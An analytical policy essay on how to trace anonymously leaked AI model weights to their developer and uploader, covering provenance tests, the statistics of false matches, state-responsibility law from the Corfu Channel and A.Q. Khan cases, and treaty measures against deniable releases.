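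Сизов (2026), in *Хто стоїть за новою ШІ «стелс-моделлю» Ox Alpha*, found that people still disagreed on 26 August about who had made Ox Alpha. One technology site had first named GLM, then added that the model might be an unreleased one from Microsoft. Some Reddit users argued that it was Chinese, and others that it could not be. Late that day Z.ai announced that Ox Alpha was its GLM-5.3-Flash, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). The company had tested an early version of GLM-5 in the same way in February, under the name Pony Alpha.

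Davis was right, but in March 2026 many people wrongly attributed another anonymous model, Hunter Alpha, to DeepSeek. It came from the phone maker Xiaomi.

The Alpha models are an imperfect guide to tracing an anonymous release of weights, because their developers hosted them and did not publish the files under those names. According to OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* page, a third party developed and operated the model and chose to stay anonymous. OpenRouter had to know where to send customers' requests, so a court could have asked it who was receiving them. A website that only stores a file may have nothing on the uploader except an email address. However, published weights let investigators examine the model itself, whereas Davis had only its answers and token counts. Z.ai also had good reason to come forward, since the free week had made Ox Alpha the most heavily used model on OpenRouter, while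 someone who had broken a treaty would have good reason to stay hidden.

### A provenance test, step by step

A provenance test asks whether one model was made by modifying another. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' answers, so it also works on models whose weights are private. It relies on modified models usually still answering much like the original.

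1. The tester writes a set of prompts, each an unfinished sentence of five to twenty words whose next word is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model continues it with "be".
2. The tester gives the same prompts to the suspect model, to every candidate parent, and to a set of control models that are not its ancestors. Each model supplies only its most likely next token.
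3. For each candidate and each control, the tester calculates μ, the share of prompts on which that model and the suspect chose the same token.
4. If a control has the highest μ, the test stops and reports no parent.
5. If a candidate has the highest μ, a statistical test checks whether its lead over each other model is larger than chance would explain. The tester sets a stricter standard for the individual comparisons because there are many of them. The candidate has to pass them all.

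The controls are needed because unrelated models often choose the same token. Among the smaller models in the study, pairs of separately trained models did so on 33 percent of prompts on average, and the most similar pair did so on 64 percent. No fixed score could therefore prove that one model was derived from another.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the suspect agrees with a candidate on 48 percent of prompts and with the closest control on 45 percent. The usual measure of such a lead is

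z = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(2m(1 − m)/T)

where m is the average of the two shares and T is the number of prompts. The candidate needs a z of at least 1.64 against its closest rival. With 1,000 prompts z is about 1.3, and the test reports nothing. With 3,000 prompts it is about 2.3, and the candidate passes.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections from Hugging Face. One had 10 widely used models with 1 to 4 billion weights and 100 models that other people derived from them. The other had 57 smaller original models, 383 known parent-and-child pairs, and 148 models with no known relatives in the collection. With 3,000 prompts, the test was right about 90 to 95 percent of the parents it named (its precision) and found the parents of 80 to 90 percent of the derived models (its recall).

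On the collection of smaller models, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised recall from 56 to 77 percent but lowered precision from 95 to 92 percent. As the invented example shows, more prompts make smaller leads count, and a small lead may come from similar training data rather than descent. More prompts therefore produce more false accusations here, although taking more measurements is the usual remedy for uncertainty.

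The choice of controls matters even more. With only four random controls, precision fell to 55 percent on the first collection and below 10 percent on the second, where many models were specialised. Coding models agree with each other more than with general models, so a tester without coding models among the controls will wrongly conclude that two unrelated coding models share an origin. In a dispute between governments, whoever chose the controls could influence the verdict, so a treaty would have to settle the choice beforehand. That would be difficult for frontier models, because there are few comparable models and many have learned from similar data.

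Frontier models are also far larger than any that Nikolić and colleagues tested. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 700 times as many as the largest model in their experiment. They assumed that nobody was trying to defeat the test. A determined developer or thief can weaken signs of origin, including marks a developer embedded on purpose, so the absence of a match does not clear anyone.

A later paper, *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), describes a method that returns a list of related models instead of a single parent. The method repeatedly looks for a model that resembles the suspect more than expected and adds it to the list, stopping when none stands out. The probability that the list includes every true relative should be at least a level chosen in advance. A list suits models such as Miqu, which have more than one ancestor or relative, but investigators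 would still have to work out from it who was responsible.

### Comparing the weights

Zhu and colleagues compare the weights themselves. Further training leaves much of a model's internal arrangement intact, and that arrangement goes back to the model's random starting weights. The test pairs each unit in a layer of one model with the most similar unit in the same layer of the other, and checks whether the paired units sit in the same positions. It then calculates a p-value, the chance that two models with separate random starts would match at least this closely.

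The 21 models with the Llama architecture make 210 pairs, of which 69 are related, and the test gave a negligible p-value for all 69. One related model, Llemma, was trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, over a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The same method confirmed Mensch's account of Miqu's ancestry. The p-value for Miqu and Llama 2 was too small for the computer to represent, while the p-value for Llama 2 and the later Llama 3.1 of similar size was 0.57, as expected for unrelated models.

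Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The exact tests found no sign that the two were related at any of four stages in their training. A test that compares models' answers would probably mistake them for related models. A second version of the weight test also works on models with different architectures, and it gave values near zero for every related pair. These values are not mathematically guaranteed to be valid p-values, but for 141 unrelated pairs they were distributed much as true p-values would be.

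This is much stronger evidence than agreement between answers, but it doesn't show which model was derived from the other, or whether both were derived from a third. It also treats a distilled model as independent of its teacher. That is correct for a promise not to release weights, because distillation produces new weights without releasing the teacher's.

The test needs the weights of both models, which is the larger difficulty for a treaty. The anonymous file is public, but the model it might have come from is on the private server of a company that may soon be accused. The company could run the comparison in a facility that both governments trust and have the result announced, but if it were guilty, it could submit the weights of some other model.

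A register could prevent a developer from giving inspectors the wrong model to compare with an anonymous upload. Each developer would submit a hash of every model above the threshold when training finished, and inspectors would check that the file they later received produced the same hash. The rival government would learn nothing about the weights from the hash. The register would not cover undeclared models, just as checks on training limits do not cover undeclared chips.

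### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

A technical match between two models can fail to settle whether one was built from the other, even when both are open, as a public dispute in July 2025 showed. On 30 June Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, published Pangu Pro MoE. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building it from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B.

In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) measured, for each layer, how widely the weights are spread in four of the matrices that control attention, the mechanism by which a model relates one word to others. This gives four curves per model, with one point per layer. They then calculated how closely one model's curves follow another's, with 1 as a perfect correlation. Pangu and Qwen scored between 0.867 and 0.973 on the four curves, with an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve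 models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

Some of the checks support the method. Nvidia's Nemotron model, openly derived from Llama 3.1, produced curves almost identical to its parent's. Alibaba made Qwen1.5-MoE by expanding a smaller model, as HonestAGI suspected Huawei of doing, and it also resembled its parent.

The case has weaknesses. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, and Yoon and colleagues don't estimate how often unrelated models would score as high as 0.927. Models within the Qwen family correlate at anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, so 0.927 is only slightly above what some Qwen models reach with each other. Each curve has only one number per layer, and smooth curves with few points are more likely to match by chance than the thousands of separate comparisons in Zhu and colleagues' test. Pangu also used a different tokeniser from Qwen, which doesn't rule out descent but removes the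 kind of evidence that helped with Ox Alpha.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge the next day, saying that the model was not based on further training of another manufacturer's model, as reported in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The accusers also had a clue from outside the weights, a copyright notice in Huawei's published code naming "The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the Chinese technology site TMTPost. The lab replied that the developers had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*.

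The notice shows that Huawei reused some code. Programmers often reuse code, so this is weak evidence that Huawei also reused the weights. I think the correlation is a good reason to investigate but a poor basis for punishment. The accuser was also hard to identify. zhangxinyue reports that the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, but the paper lists six names.

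The dispute between Huawei and Alibaba would matter less under a treaty than it did to the two companies. Both are Chinese, so Beijing would be the government to approach whichever company had trained the model. Investigators who cannot tell which of two laboratories trained a model may still be able to name the country.

### Marks and traces of training data

A developer who expects a leak can embed a mark in the model in advance. In one common approach, the developer trains the model to give a fixed response to a secret phrase, and later tries the phrase on a suspect model. *KinGuard* (2026) describes a less conspicuous mark, made by training the model further on a secret collection of texts. The developer then gives a suspect model the first half of each text and measures whether it predicts the second half better than it does for texts outside the collection. The experiments used three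 open models of about 7 to 8 billion weights.

A developer can check for its mark without access to anyone else's private model, which is a large advantage after an anonymous upload. But only the developer knows the secret needed to detect the mark, and a company that wanted to avoid blame could choose not to mention that its mark was there. Governments could require each developer to deposit the secret with a trusted third party before any dispute, so that neither the company nor its rival could choose afterwards whether to use it.

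Training leaves unplanned traces in a model, which tends to retain more of what it saw late in training than early. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this to test whether a suspect model reflects the order in which a developer presented the training data. Two laboratories might use much the same public text, but they would be unlikely to shuffle it into the same order. Four models that had not followed either of two known orders gave p-values above 0.1, as they should. Detection took a lot of output in one experiment, where 20 million tokens gave a p-value of 0.01 or less with every reference model the researchers used for comparison.

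The test requires a record of the order of the training data, which a laboratory would normally keep private. Yonadav Shavit's proposal for checking a training limit would have developers save such a record. If the two governments had agreed to monitor training, an investigator tracing a leaked model could start from a list of declared runs, with their data orders and saved copies of the weights. The investigator would have no such list if the governments had agreed only not to release weights.

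### How much a match is worth

Even a good test can mislead when there are many suspects. Suppose that 20 laboratories could equally well have trained an anonymous model, and that a test matches the true one 95 percent of the time and a wrong one 2 percent of the time. Investigators test one laboratory and get a match. The chance that it trained the model is

0.95 / (0.95 + 19 × 0.02) = 0.95 / 1.33 ≈ 71 percent

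The 19 in the formula stands for the other laboratories, any of which could be the real source. Suppose investigators tested the same laboratory against 1,000 such uploads, 50 of which it had trained. The test would correctly match about 48 of those 50 and wrongly match 19 of the other 950, so 19 of about 67 matches would be false.

Distillation makes tests based on answers less reliable. If laboratories train on each other's outputs, their models give similar answers, and the rate of false matches might rise to 10 percent. The probability that a matching laboratory is the source would then be 0.95 / (0.95 + 19 × 0.1), or 33 percent, so a match would more likely be wrong than right. The match is still evidence, since it raises the probability from 5 percent, but no government should impose sanctions based on it.

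The experiments produced better figures partly because a suspect was more likely to be the true parent. When Nikolić and colleagues gave their test a named suspect parent, its precision was close to 100 percent. On their first collection, they used 100 true pairs and 100 false ones, so half the suspects were true parents.

Investigators can do better by testing all 20 laboratories and accepting the result only if exactly one matches. The table assumes that false matches are independent of each other.

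| Chance that a wrong laboratory matches | Confidence after testing one laboratory | Confidence if all 20 are tested and only one matches | How often only one matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | Over 99% | 93% |
| 2% | 71% | 98% | 66% |
| 10% | 33% | 90% | 14% |

Testing every laboratory helps a great deal at a false-match rate of 2 percent. At 10 percent it rarely gives a usable answer, because on average almost two innocent laboratories also match. Distillation would also break the assumption of independence, since laboratories that learned from the same model would tend to match together. The list of laboratories must also be complete. If there is a one in ten chance that the model came from a laboratory missing from the list, the 98 percent in the second row falls to 94 percent.

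Investigators need less evidence to name a country than to name a laboratory. Suppose ten of the 20 laboratories are Chinese and ten are American, and a single test with a 2 percent false-match rate matches the model to a Chinese laboratory. The chance that this laboratory trained the model is 71 percent. Some of the remaining 29 percent falls on the nine other Chinese laboratories, so the chance that the model is Chinese is about 85 percent. With a 10 percent false-match rate, it is about 65 percent, not much better than the 50 percent before the test.

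A second piece of evidence can raise confidence sharply if it is independent of the first. If a Chinese laboratory that had already matched also used a rare tokeniser, found at only one in ten of the others, the probability that it was the source would rise from 71 to about 96 percent. If it had that tokeniser because it built on the same open model as several rivals, the two clues would overlap and the gain would be much smaller. Davis had several clues about Ox Alpha, but a shared product line could explain most of them, so they pointed clearly to one company and could not have identified one model with the same certainty.

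### From the developer to the uploader

Even if a test of the weights proved who trained a model, it would not show how the model was released. The developer might have published it deliberately, perhaps on its government's orders. An employee might have taken a copy, a customer might have passed one on, or a foreign intelligence service might have stolen it. The file is the same in each case, so a match is equally likely in all of them and does not change their relative odds.

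The draft non-release commitment requires each government to prevent publication "from its territory". If a thief steals an American model and uploads it from a third country, the United States has arguably kept its promise, so identifying the American developer does not prove a violation. Investigators also need to know who uploaded the model, from where, and whether the thief had help. It is a separate legal question what a government owes when a company it tolerates is responsible for the release.

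The main evidence is the distribution trail, where investigators can look for the earliest copy, the account that posted it, the connection that account used, and any payment for storage. They can also try to identify which version of the model leaked, since developers often hold several versions, with different precision or at different stages of training, and may have given each to different people. Identifying the version narrows the search only if few people had it. Meta had given LLaMA to many researchers, and Mensch said that Mistral had distributed the old model behind Miqu "quite openly".

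Marks can also help at this stage if the developer puts a different one in each customer's copy. Mensch described the leaked copy of Miqu as watermarked. A customer-specific mark can identify the customer whose copy leaked, but not the employee who copied it or the intruder who broke into the customer's network. It also gives every customer a reason to guard its copy.

Most other evidence is inside the developer's own systems. Access logs may show who opened the weights and when a large file left the network. A rival government will not trust the developer's summary of those logs, and the developer will not want foreign investigators to read the originals. Explaining an anonymous upload therefore brings back the problem of protecting secrets. The request for access would be narrower than under a training limit, because it would concern one company and one model, but it would come when the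 two governments trusted each other least.

### Uploads meant to incriminate

Provenance tests can identify a model's developer but not who uploaded it, and a state could exploit this. Suppose that China's intelligence services stole an American model and published it anonymously, or that American ones did the same with a Chinese model. The tests would correctly identify the developer, and the thief's government could then accuse the developer's government of breaking the treaty. Better tests would make the accusation more convincing. The accuser could use the alleged breach to justify leaving the treaty or publishing its own models.

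A forger might not need the model. Yoon and colleagues note that earlier researchers had shown how to imitate the watermark in another company's text and so frame an innocent provider. That work was on text, and imitating a model's weights closely enough to pass the test of Zhu and colleagues would be a different problem. The risk of forgery is still a reason not to rely on a mark alone, especially if its secret may have leaked.

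An upload of this kind would harm the thief's own interests. A stolen model is most useful while nobody else knows about the theft, and publishing it gives it to criminals and the thief's enemies. It might also show the victim how the thief got in. The plot makes most sense when the model is about to be overtaken anyway, or when the thief's government already wants a reason to abandon the agreement. I expect ordinary leaks to be more common.

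Even if nobody ever attempts to steal a model's weights, the possibility of theft gives a government that published them on purpose a plausible excuse. It can say that foreign spies stole them, as the victim of a real theft would. People who suspected Mistral of a deliberate leak in January 2024 had no way to check its explanation, and Mensch's relaxed response was consistent with either not minding the leak or making the best of it.

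An honest government could distinguish itself by reporting a theft early. If a company reports a theft before the weights appear, and its government passes on the report through the incident channel, the claim is much more credible than one made the day after an upload. A dishonest government could also send a false warning, but it would have to admit a security failure to a rival and let investigators look for traces of a break-in that never happened. Many real victims could not give an early warning, because companies often learn of a theft only when their files turn up in public.

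## When a state answers for a leak from a laboratory it tolerates

Suppose a model well above the agreed line has appeared on a file-sharing site under an invented name, and provenance tests have shown, to both governments' satisfaction, that a particular Chinese company trained it. An official may have told the company to post the file and keep quiet. The company's managers may have decided to post it themselves, with officials who knew of the plan letting it happen. Or a thief or an angry employee may have taken the file, to the surprise of both the company and the government. The same three explanations would apply to an American model.

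The government broke its promise if it ordered the leak, and it is a victim if somebody stole the weights from the company. If it chose to ignore what the company was doing, the answer depends on what the promise required it to do. Missile treaties rarely raise this question because governments own the missiles.

### Why the evidence can be the same

The file is identical in all three cases, and the upload may be too. An employee following orders would use a throwaway account and a borrowed connection, as a competent thief would. Whether or not the government was involved, it would deny involvement the next day and announce an inquiry, and it might arrest someone.

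The evidence of whether a state ordered a leak or tolerated it lies in a phone call, a meeting, or an access log on the company's servers. Officials can give an order without writing it down, and toleration leaves even fewer traces because it consists of things they did not do. A rival state's intelligence service might intercept the call, but proving its case in public would mean revealing that it can listen to such calls, which it may not want to do if it hopes to keep listening.

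### Degrees of involvement

Investigators of cyberattacks met this problem first. In *Beyond Attribution*, Healey (2012) argued that analysts focus too much on identifying the attacking machines, which rarely succeeds because attackers can easily hide on the internet. Since knowing who is to blame can matter more to a policymaker than knowing who carried out the attack, he thought governments would do better to hold nations responsible for major attacks that come from their territory or that their citizens carry out.

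Healey ranks a state's part in an attack on a ten-step scale, from a government that helps to stop the attack to one whose own forces carry it out alongside hired outsiders. The table applies seven of these steps to an upload of model weights, and its last column shows how the general law of state responsibility treats each one.

| The government's part | What it might look like here | Is the upload the state's own act? |
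|---|---|---|
| Forbids it and helps to stop it | Police arrest the uploader and get copies removed | No |
| Forbids it but cannot stop it | Officials try, and new copies keep appearing | No |
| Knows and does nothing | Officials hear of a planned upload and let it go ahead | No, though the state may have failed in a duty to prevent it |
| Encourages it | Officials reward companies that publish | Probably not |
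| Orders it | A ministry tells a company to post the file anonymously | Yes |
| Loses control of its own people | An army unit posts the file against orders | Yes, if the unit was acting in its official role |
| Does it directly | An intelligence service posts the file | Yes |

The scale works best for attacks that last. If hostile traffic flows from a country for a week, the victim can ask that country's government to stop it and learn a good deal from the response. An upload of model weights is over in minutes, so the government can do little to show good faith beyond removing copies and finding the culprit.

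Toleration is easiest to establish when a company publishes under its own name. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Beijing can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means. He infers that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Officials also have reasons to like open models, which, in Webster's account, win China goodwill and may bring customers to its cloud companies. The models also help startups attract investors and staff, and suit companies that lack the chips to serve every user themselves.

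Webster also thinks that, as of August, Beijing had not decided how to balance openness against control. Healey's scale has no step for this kind of toleration, in which officials let something happen because they have not made up their minds. Once a treaty was in force, Beijing could hardly plead indecision over a release that a company had advertised. After an anonymous upload, it could say that it had known nothing, and the case would depend on whether anyone could show otherwise.

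### What the law counts as a state's own act

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on when a state is responsible for a wrongful act. The articles are not a treaty, but lawyers generally regard most of them as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. The articles start from the rule that the acts of private people are not acts of their state.

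Under article 8, a state answers for what people do if it instructed, directed or controlled the particular act. In the 1980s the United States paid and supported the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, held the United States responsible for its own support but not for everything the contras did, because nobody had shown that it controlled the particular operations. The tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test of "overall control", though it was deciding which rules of war applied to armed forces.

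A laboratory that depends on state money and goodwill would be in much the same position as the contras, and its state would be responsible for an upload only if the government was involved. State ownership alone is not enough. A tribunal on American claims against Iran did not hold the Iranian state responsible when its national oil company seized property, because there was no proof that the state had used its ownership to bring about the seizure. General encouragement is an even weaker basis for responsibility. A government that gives private parties lawful instructions is not normally responsible if they carry them out unlawfully, so Xi's call to encourage open source would not make a forbidden upload China's act.

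The law is stricter about a state's own employees. Under article 7, a state answers for officials who exceed their authority or disobey orders, as long as they were acting in their official capacity. If the director of a government laboratory publishes a model against instructions, the law treats that as an act of the state. A technician there who sells a copy to a friend is probably acting privately, so the state would not answer for the sale under this rule. Article 7 does not apply to the companies that make most of the two superpowers' leading models.

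A government can also become responsible for a leak after it happens. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the court held Iran at fault for failing to protect it. Once Ayatollah Khomeini had approved the occupation and decided to prolong it, the occupation itself became an act of the Iranian state. Article 11 covers such cases, but the state has to adopt the conduct as its own, and approval alone is not enough. A government that welcomed an anonymous upload in a speech would therefore not be responsible for it, but one that ordered its cloud companies to host the file and keep it online might be.

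These rules determine whose act the upload was. Whether the state broke its promise also depends on the word "ensure" in the draft clause. A strict reading would make every publication from a state's territory a breach, however hard the government tried to prevent it. A softer reading would require only reasonable precautions. In a 1988 case about a demonstration in Austria, the European Court of Human Rights held that governments must take reasonable measures to let such events proceed peacefully but cannot guarantee the result. If negotiators left the word undefined, states would have to argue over its meaning in the hardest cases.

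### The mines in the Corfu Channel

A state can be held responsible for its own failure to act even when nobody knows who did the harm. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers, *Saumarez* and *Volage*, struck mines in Albanian waters, and sailors died. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the same channel, which the Royal Navy had earlier swept and found clear. The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* examines Britain's alternative claims that Albania had laid the mines, had connived with two Yugoslav warships that laid them, or had at least known about them.

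Britain barely tried to prove that Albania, which had no navy, had laid the mines itself. It had a witness who said he had watched Yugoslav ships load mines, but the judges wanted more certainty for such a serious charge. They concluded that the minelayers were unknown, but still found Albania responsible because they were sure it had known about the minelaying.

The court inferred that Albania knew about the minelaying. Albania had been watching the strait closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, and the minelayers would have needed at least two hours. Experts sent by the court kept watch from the lookout post on a moonless night for a small, blacked-out motor ship. They heard its engine at 1,800 metres and saw it at 570. Albania's later conduct also counted against it. It protested about the British minesweeping but not about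 the mines, and it opened no judicial investigation, whereas Greece had appointed a commission at once. On the day of the explosions, Albanian lookouts reported the warships almost two hours before the first one struck a mine, but Albania did not warn the ships.

Much of this would also apply to a leaked model. A state is not responsible for a harmful act merely because it happened on its territory, and the accuser still has to prove the case. But the state may have to explain itself, and it cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. Because the accuser cannot investigate on foreign soil, it may rely on circumstantial evidence that leaves no room for reasonable doubt. A state that knows of a danger in time to warn those at risk must do so.

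Albania lost because its coastguards could not have missed the minelaying. Copying weights takes minutes and looks like a data centre's other traffic, so no experiment would show that a government must have noticed it. Albania's vigilance was also part of the case against it, so a government that registers every strong model and watches its laboratories closely would find it harder to plead ignorance than one that never asked. A treaty that held states responsible only for leaks they knew about would reward officials for not looking.

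States have since applied the same principle to computer networks. CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* describes a UN norm under which states agree not to knowingly allow the use of their territory for wrongful acts, and it traces this responsibility to a state's jurisdiction over its territory. Canada's legal position, published by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, is that states cannot escape responsibility by acting through proxies, provided the proxies act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. So a government that only fails to stop a wrongful act may still breach the norm, but someone would have to prove that it knew about the act.

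### The Khan network

The closest precedent for a deniable transfer of dangerous technology is the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work. On 4 February 2004 he admitted on television that he had secretly supplied nuclear weapons technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran over two decades, according to Yourish and D'Souza's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*. He said the government had never given "any kind of authorization", according to PBS NewsHour's *Pakistani President Pardons Nuclear Scientist* (2004). President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him almost at once.

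The physical evidence had pointed to Khan much as a provenance test would. Inspectors who saw Iran's centrifuges in February 2003 recognised a Dutch design with distinctive modifications. The design could show where the technology came from, but not whether generals had approved the sale.

American officials accepted the account that cleared Pakistan's government. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms-control official, said that Khan's laboratory had "extraordinary autonomy" and could probably use military aircraft without others in the military knowing why. He promised sanctions if information emerged linking the government to the transfers, The Washington Times (2004) reported. Mohamed ElBaradei, who ran the International Atomic Energy Agency, was less satisfied and told reporters that Khan "was not working alone".

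Bolton's description is an odd legal defence. Khan ran a state laboratory and sent goods on military aircraft, so he looks very much like an official acting in his official capacity, whether or not his superiors knew. Article 7 would at least have given Washington an argument that Pakistan was responsible, but Washington had reasons not to make it. Pakistan was a key ally in the war in Afghanistan, and Yourish and D'Souza note that the White House neither complained about the pardon nor asked in public how far the military was involved. Pakistan also had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Washington could not accuse it of breaking it.

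Pakistan did have to act. In September 2004 it passed an export control law with prison terms of up to 14 years, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation. It questioned members of the network and shared some of what it learned with Washington. But it prosecuted none of them, and in 2006 it released the last detainee and treated the case as closed. It never let American or international investigators interview Khan. Meanwhile it received about $700 million a year in American aid.

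The State Department imposed the penalties on 13 people and three companies in January 2009, nearly five years after the confession. Its *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009) listed Pakistan among the governments that had helped to shut the network down. The Arms Control Association reported that Khan had by then withdrawn his confession, saying it was "not of [his] own free will". Pakistan lifted its restrictions on him soon after the penalties, which Washington called "regrettable".

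The Khan case suggests that governments can decide who is responsible for political reasons before the evidence is clear. Washington wanted Pakistan's help, so it took the lenient view. The United States or China might likewise accept a weak excuse from the other to keep a treaty, or reject a good one to leave it. Spies could also follow Khan's shipments, bank transfers and travel over several years, whereas someone who uploads a file once leaves much less evidence.

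### How believable a theft would be

The credibility of a claim that model weights were stolen depends on how likely a thief was to succeed. Researchers measure this with a scale from a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a laboratory and defines five levels of security. A laboratory at level 1 can stop amateurs, one at level 3 can stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at level 5 can withstand a state that has made it a priority target.

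No company publishes its security level. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, they are at about level 3, which is not enough against states, and a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. Both levels are informed estimates that have not been audited. If they are roughly right, a determined intelligence service could probably steal the weights of most leading models, so a claim of theft would be plausible.

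When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to only about 40 companies, but a handful of people in a private chat group reportedly reached the model the same day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed where the model was from information hackers had taken from another company. The group was reportedly still using the model two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

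These people could use the model but did not have its weights, and Anthropic could still cut them off. The case is therefore weak evidence of how easily someone could copy the weights, which companies guard more closely, but better evidence of how much companies know. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access, making a leak nearly inevitable. His claim that China must already have got in was a guess.

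Numbers like his matter because they affect how much an upload proves. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people can reach a model's weights and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of a leak that year is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5 percent. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance of an upload that the government ordered or tolerated. If the weights then appear online, the government is to blame in about one case in ten. If the company lets just 50 people reach the weights and nothing else changes, the chance of a leak falls to 0.5 percent, and the government is to blame in about two cases out of three.

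### Making the state answer whatever happened

A treaty could make each state answer for any model above the line that a developer trained on its territory and that later became public, whoever uploaded it. This goes beyond the Corfu judgment, but states can accept stricter duties by treaty than general international law imposes. Investigators would only need to establish which country the model was trained in, which is easier than identifying the uploader. Governments would also have a strong reason to make their laboratories guard the weights, and only governments have the power to make them do it.

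The objection to holding a state responsible for such a leak is that this punishes victims and can reward thieves. Suppose the penalty is 12, in the same invented units as the earlier deterrence condition, and the accusing government collects it. That government's spies could steal a model from the accused state's laboratory and publish it. If they have a 20 percent chance of exposure, the expected reward is 0.8 × 12, or 9.6. If their government loses 25 when exposed, and a public model does 4 units of harm to their own country either way, the expected loss is 0.2 × 25 + 4, or 9, so the theft is worthwhile. Sending the money to a fund for repairing software instead of to the accuser would remove most of the incentive, though a rival might still welcome the damage.

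The United States would probably resist this rule more than China would. American companies have the strongest closed models and so the most worth stealing, and under this rule their government would be held responsible for each successful theft.

A compromise would charge victims less. Let F be the full penalty for a deliberate breach and V the lower charge for a genuine victim. A guilty government would then claim to be a victim, and an inquiry would see through the claim with probability q. With a as the chance of identifying the right country, the treaty deters a breach worth G if

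a × [q × F + (1 − q) × V] > G

Suppose a is 0.85, the confidence for a country after one good match in an earlier example, and G is 10. If F is 25 and V, the charge to victims, is 5, then q must be at least about 0.34, meaning that the inquiry must expose about one faked theft in three. If victims pay nothing, it must expose nearly half. If they pay 12, no inquiry is necessary, but innocent governments must pay enough to deter guilty ones. A government that fakes a theft convincingly also pays only the victims' charge for its upload.

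### Checking a claim of theft

The remaining remedies either make real leaks rarer or help an inquiry to recognise false ones.

A duty to secure weights would require both states to meet an agreed level of security for models above the line. A government would be in breach if one of its laboratories fell short, even if nothing leaked. At level 3, a government's claim that criminals stole the file would be less believable, but it could still blame foreign spies. Level 5 would make both claims less believable, but on current estimates nobody has reached it. Inspectors would also have to check compliance, and an inspector who confirms that a laboratory can resist 38 kinds of attack also learns which of them it resists badly. That information would be very useful to a rival's intelligence service. Inspectors from a third country could report only a pass or a fail, though both governments would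 have to trust them to keep the details secret.

Records of who holds copies would narrow the search for the source of a leak after an upload. Companies could log every copy and every person who opened one, and send the other side a hash of the log each week so that nobody could secretly rewrite it later. The log would stay private unless the model appeared online. Opening it then might reveal which ministries and military units use the model. A guilty company could leave a copy out of the log, and the log would rarely contain an intruder's real name. In the Mythos case, a list of approved companies would not have included the people in the chat group.

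Fingerprints deposited in confidence mainly help identify who trained the model, but they do not show whether the state ordered the release or someone stole the weights. Customer-specific marks would help more, but a government planning an upload could post a copy marked for a foreign customer, and the evidence would then point to that customer. Two people with differently marked copies might also compare them to find and remove the marks.

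Prompt notice takes less effort and gives the clearest signal. Suppose that, before seeing any evidence, observers think there is a 10 percent chance that the government ordered an upload, a 30 percent chance that it looked away and a 60 percent chance of theft. Suppose also that real victims discover and report a theft before publication 30 percent of the time, while governments that ordered the upload or looked away send a false warning 5 percent of the time. The table shows what observers should then believe.

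| What happened before the upload | Ordered | Tolerated | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government reported a theft | 2.5% | 7.5% | 90% |
| It reported nothing | 12% | 36% | 52% |

Silence barely changes the odds that a state is guilty, so a treaty could fairly give credit for notice but not treat silence as guilt. Giving notice also has a drawback for the sender. A rival learns that the weights have leaked before anyone has published them, and its spies may go looking for the thief. If the rival is the thief, it learns that its victim knows about the theft.

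A duty to investigate would build on the Corfu ruling that a state must explain itself. The treaty could set a deadline for a first report and require the government to preserve logs and let a joint panel interview staff. Pakistan had no duty to allow such interviews in the Khan case, and it ran its own inquiry, kept the main witness from foreigners and then closed the file. The treaty could also count a refusal of access as evidence against the government. But governments refuse access for other reasons too. Saddam Hussein kept inspectors out of his palaces for his own safety, and a government might refuse interviews because the people who could explain a leak also work on military projects.

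Chips might let a panel examine a private model without seeing its contents. Scher and Thiergart describe trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that run only code both sides have approved and hide the data from both. The method could confirm that a company had submitted its real model for comparison with the uploaded file. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded state. The comparison also would not show who uploaded the file.

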